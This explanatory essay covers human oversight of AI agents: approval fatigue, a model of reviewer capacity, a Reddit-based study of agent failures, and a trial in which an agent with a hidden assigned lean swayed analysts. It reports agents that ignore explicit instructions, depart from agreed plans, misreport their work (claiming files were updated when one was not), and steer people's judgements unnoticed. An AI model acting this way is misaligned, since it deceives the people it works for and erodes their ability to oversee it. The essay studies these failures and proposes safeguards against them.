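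These estimates assume a reading speed of 250 words a minute and allow no time for thought. They also count all the agents' output, much of which nobody needs to read, but employees have had to choose what to look at, which also takes time. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that the share of employees' interactive sessions spent managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. Agents were waiting for a person for 80% of the elapsed time in sessions. A checkpoint therefore takes the reviewer's time and also delays the agent, unless the agent has other work that doesn't depend on the answer.

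Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that reviewing an agent's work also makes people worse at reviewing ("oversight degrades the overseer"). People who approve one request after another stop paying close attention, which researchers call approval fatigue. Over longer periods, they get less practice at the underlying work and become less able to spot mistakes in it. If developers train an agent on these approvals, it may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make the next reviewer even less careful.

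They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise a plan already under way. That difference is real, but much of their evidence comes from older kinds of automation and from users' own reports, and the feedback loop is a prediction. An editor who reviews twenty decisions in six months has little reason to tire, and still chooses and edits essays during the reviews. The argument applies more strongly to an editor who approves all 2,000.

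In that case, more review can mean less protection. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request from a coding agent, and finds that the safest policy sends the reviewer fewer requests than it could. The result comes from a model rather than observations of reviewers, but simple arithmetic shows how it can happen. Suppose the editor would catch 90% of mistakes when reviewing only the twenty shaping decisions, but 20% when reviewing everything. If the agent gets 15% of the other 1,980 decisions wrong, the full review catches about 59 small mistakes, which saves perhaps five hours at five minutes each. But it also lowers the chance of catching the one expected shaping mistake from 90% to 20%, which loses 35 hours on average.

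Some failures are hard to notice even for an alert reviewer. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 Reddit posts for cases in which an agent did a job in a way the user hadn't expected. They found 6,623 of them in 4,367 posts:

- Agents that kept running without making progress accounted for 15% of the cases.
- Agents ignored explicit instructions in 13% and departed from the expected course, such as an agreed plan, in 12%.
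- In another 10%, agents misreported what they had done. One claimed to have updated 15 files when it had left one of them unchanged.

An editor who reads only the agent's summary would miss failures of the last kind. The posts came mostly from programmers, and people post about memorable failures, so each kind's share of the posts doesn't show how common it is.

The team then showed descriptions of failures to 73 experienced users. Users generally rated the more serious kinds of failure as harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61. Some of these ratings were guesses, because users had experienced the failure in only 187 of the 365 cases they rated. Users who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious than those who hadn't.

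Users' memories were also a poor guide. When asked at the start to recall a time an agent had let them down, only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure of this kind. No one mentioned excessive flattery or apology, although 13 of the 16 people later asked about it had experienced it. An editor who has no complaints may therefore have forgotten problems or never noticed them. Poor matches to taste are probably harder to spot than most of the failures in the study, since they don't crash a program or leave a file unchanged.

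### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Even a reviewer who reads carefully may approve work for reasons that have little to do with their own preferences. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this in a randomised trial (*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Anthropic, October 2026). Fifty professional analysts spent about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, estimating the effect of an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended whether to expand or end it. They had to make five decisions, each between two defensible options. Turner (2026) lists these decisions in *AI advice and expert judgment*.

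| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure success | Yield per unit of operating cost | Yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences in their levels | Compare their changes over time |
| Which farms to assess | All members | Only enrolled farms |
| How to weight farms | By production | Equally |
| What to recommend | End the programme | Expand it |

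For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had instructions, hidden from the analysts, to make an honest case for that option without falsifying data, and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way.

On the first four decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. The coin flip therefore changed the probability of choosing a given option by 72 percentage points. When analysts had already taken a side and the agent argued for the other, they switched 60% of the time, according to Wright (2026) in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*. The agent's lean raised the switching rate by 53 percentage points.

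The agent's influence on the final recommendation was less certain. Its lean on that decision moved recommendations by 17 points, which could be chance (p = 0.069). But the earlier choices also affected the result. In an unplanned analysis, the coin flips alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

The analysts' own accounts revealed little of this. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. About half (52%) considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the study, adds that analysts who always followed the agent were as confident in their recommendations as the others. Six people guessed the study was about AI's influence,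 but nobody suspected that the agent's views had been assigned.

On 77% of decisions, the agent stated its view before the analyst had taken a position, and it rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. On 39% of decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

### Persuasion and approval

One reply is that the analysts behaved sensibly. The agent gave honest reasons for a defensible option, and none of the analysts had farming experience. They also remembered most of their decisions accurately, so they had paid some attention. Someone without a firm view can reasonably accept a good argument, and may then hold that view as sincerely as any other. Herdağdelen and colleagues accept that their results can't distinguish analysts who were persuaded from those who went along.

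The distinction matters less than it might seem for an agent trying to learn the editor's taste. If the editor would have accepted a good case for either option, their approval of one is weak evidence of what they liked beforehand. Suppose the agent's choices fit the editor's taste 85% of the time, and the editor approves 95% of the choices that fit and 60% of those that don't. An approval then raises the probability that a choice fits only from 85% to 90%. An objection is much more informative. It raises the probability that the choice doesn't fit from 15% to 59%. The agent should therefore give objections and edits far more weight than approvals. If it weights them equally, it may mistake its own preferences for the editor's.

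Persuasion matters more to the editor. If the agent's reasons lead them to like a plan and they still like it when the book comes out, they may have lost nothing. The study lasted about an hour, so it can't show whether the analysts would have stood by their choices. The agent may also persuade many people in the same direction. Without an assigned lean, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If a hundred editors let the same model decide whatever they had no firm view on, their anthologies would be more alike than their tastes are.

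The 86% figure probably overstates how often an editor would follow an agent on matters of taste. The team had told the agent to argue for one side, the analysts had no stake in the fictional cooperative, and nearly a third of them had at most two years of experience in analysis. An editor choosing essays for their own book knows the subject and cares about the result. But they may be more like the analysts on questions they have never considered, such as whether the book should argue a case, and those decisions can shape the rest. The study also had only one task, and the team registered its analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started.

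### Getting the principal's view first

The simplest safeguard is for the editor to record a preference before seeing the agent's. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this to prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one hears. The editor may still change their mind, as most of the analysts who had taken a side did when the agent disagreed. But the agent can learn from both answers, and the first shows what the editor thought before hearing the agent's argument. In the earlier example, if recording a preference first meant that the editor approved only 20% of the choices that didn't fit, an approval would raise the probability of a fit to 96%.

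Sometimes the editor has no preference yet because they haven't seen the options. The agent can then show two sample sections, in random order and without saying which it favours, and ask the editor to choose before it gives its reasons. Turner suggests that an analyst's standing instructions should require an agent to point out each judgement call and explain why a competent person might decide differently. An editor could ask for the same, to hear the best case for both a book that shows a range of views and one that argues for a position.

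The agent can also test how reliable the editor's approval is. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. For matters of taste, the agent could occasionally propose an option it expects the editor to reject, if the editor has agreed to such tests beforehand. If the editor approves most of these, either the agent has misjudged their taste or they are no longer reviewing closely. A preference recorded before the test would help show which.

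These safeguards take effort, and Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people may dislike systems designed to keep them from relying too heavily on AI. The analyst study proposed similar measures but didn't test them. The safeguards are easiest to justify when the editor makes few decisions and each one matters. Spending two minutes writing down a preference before each of the twenty shaping decisions would take the editor 40 minutes over six months.
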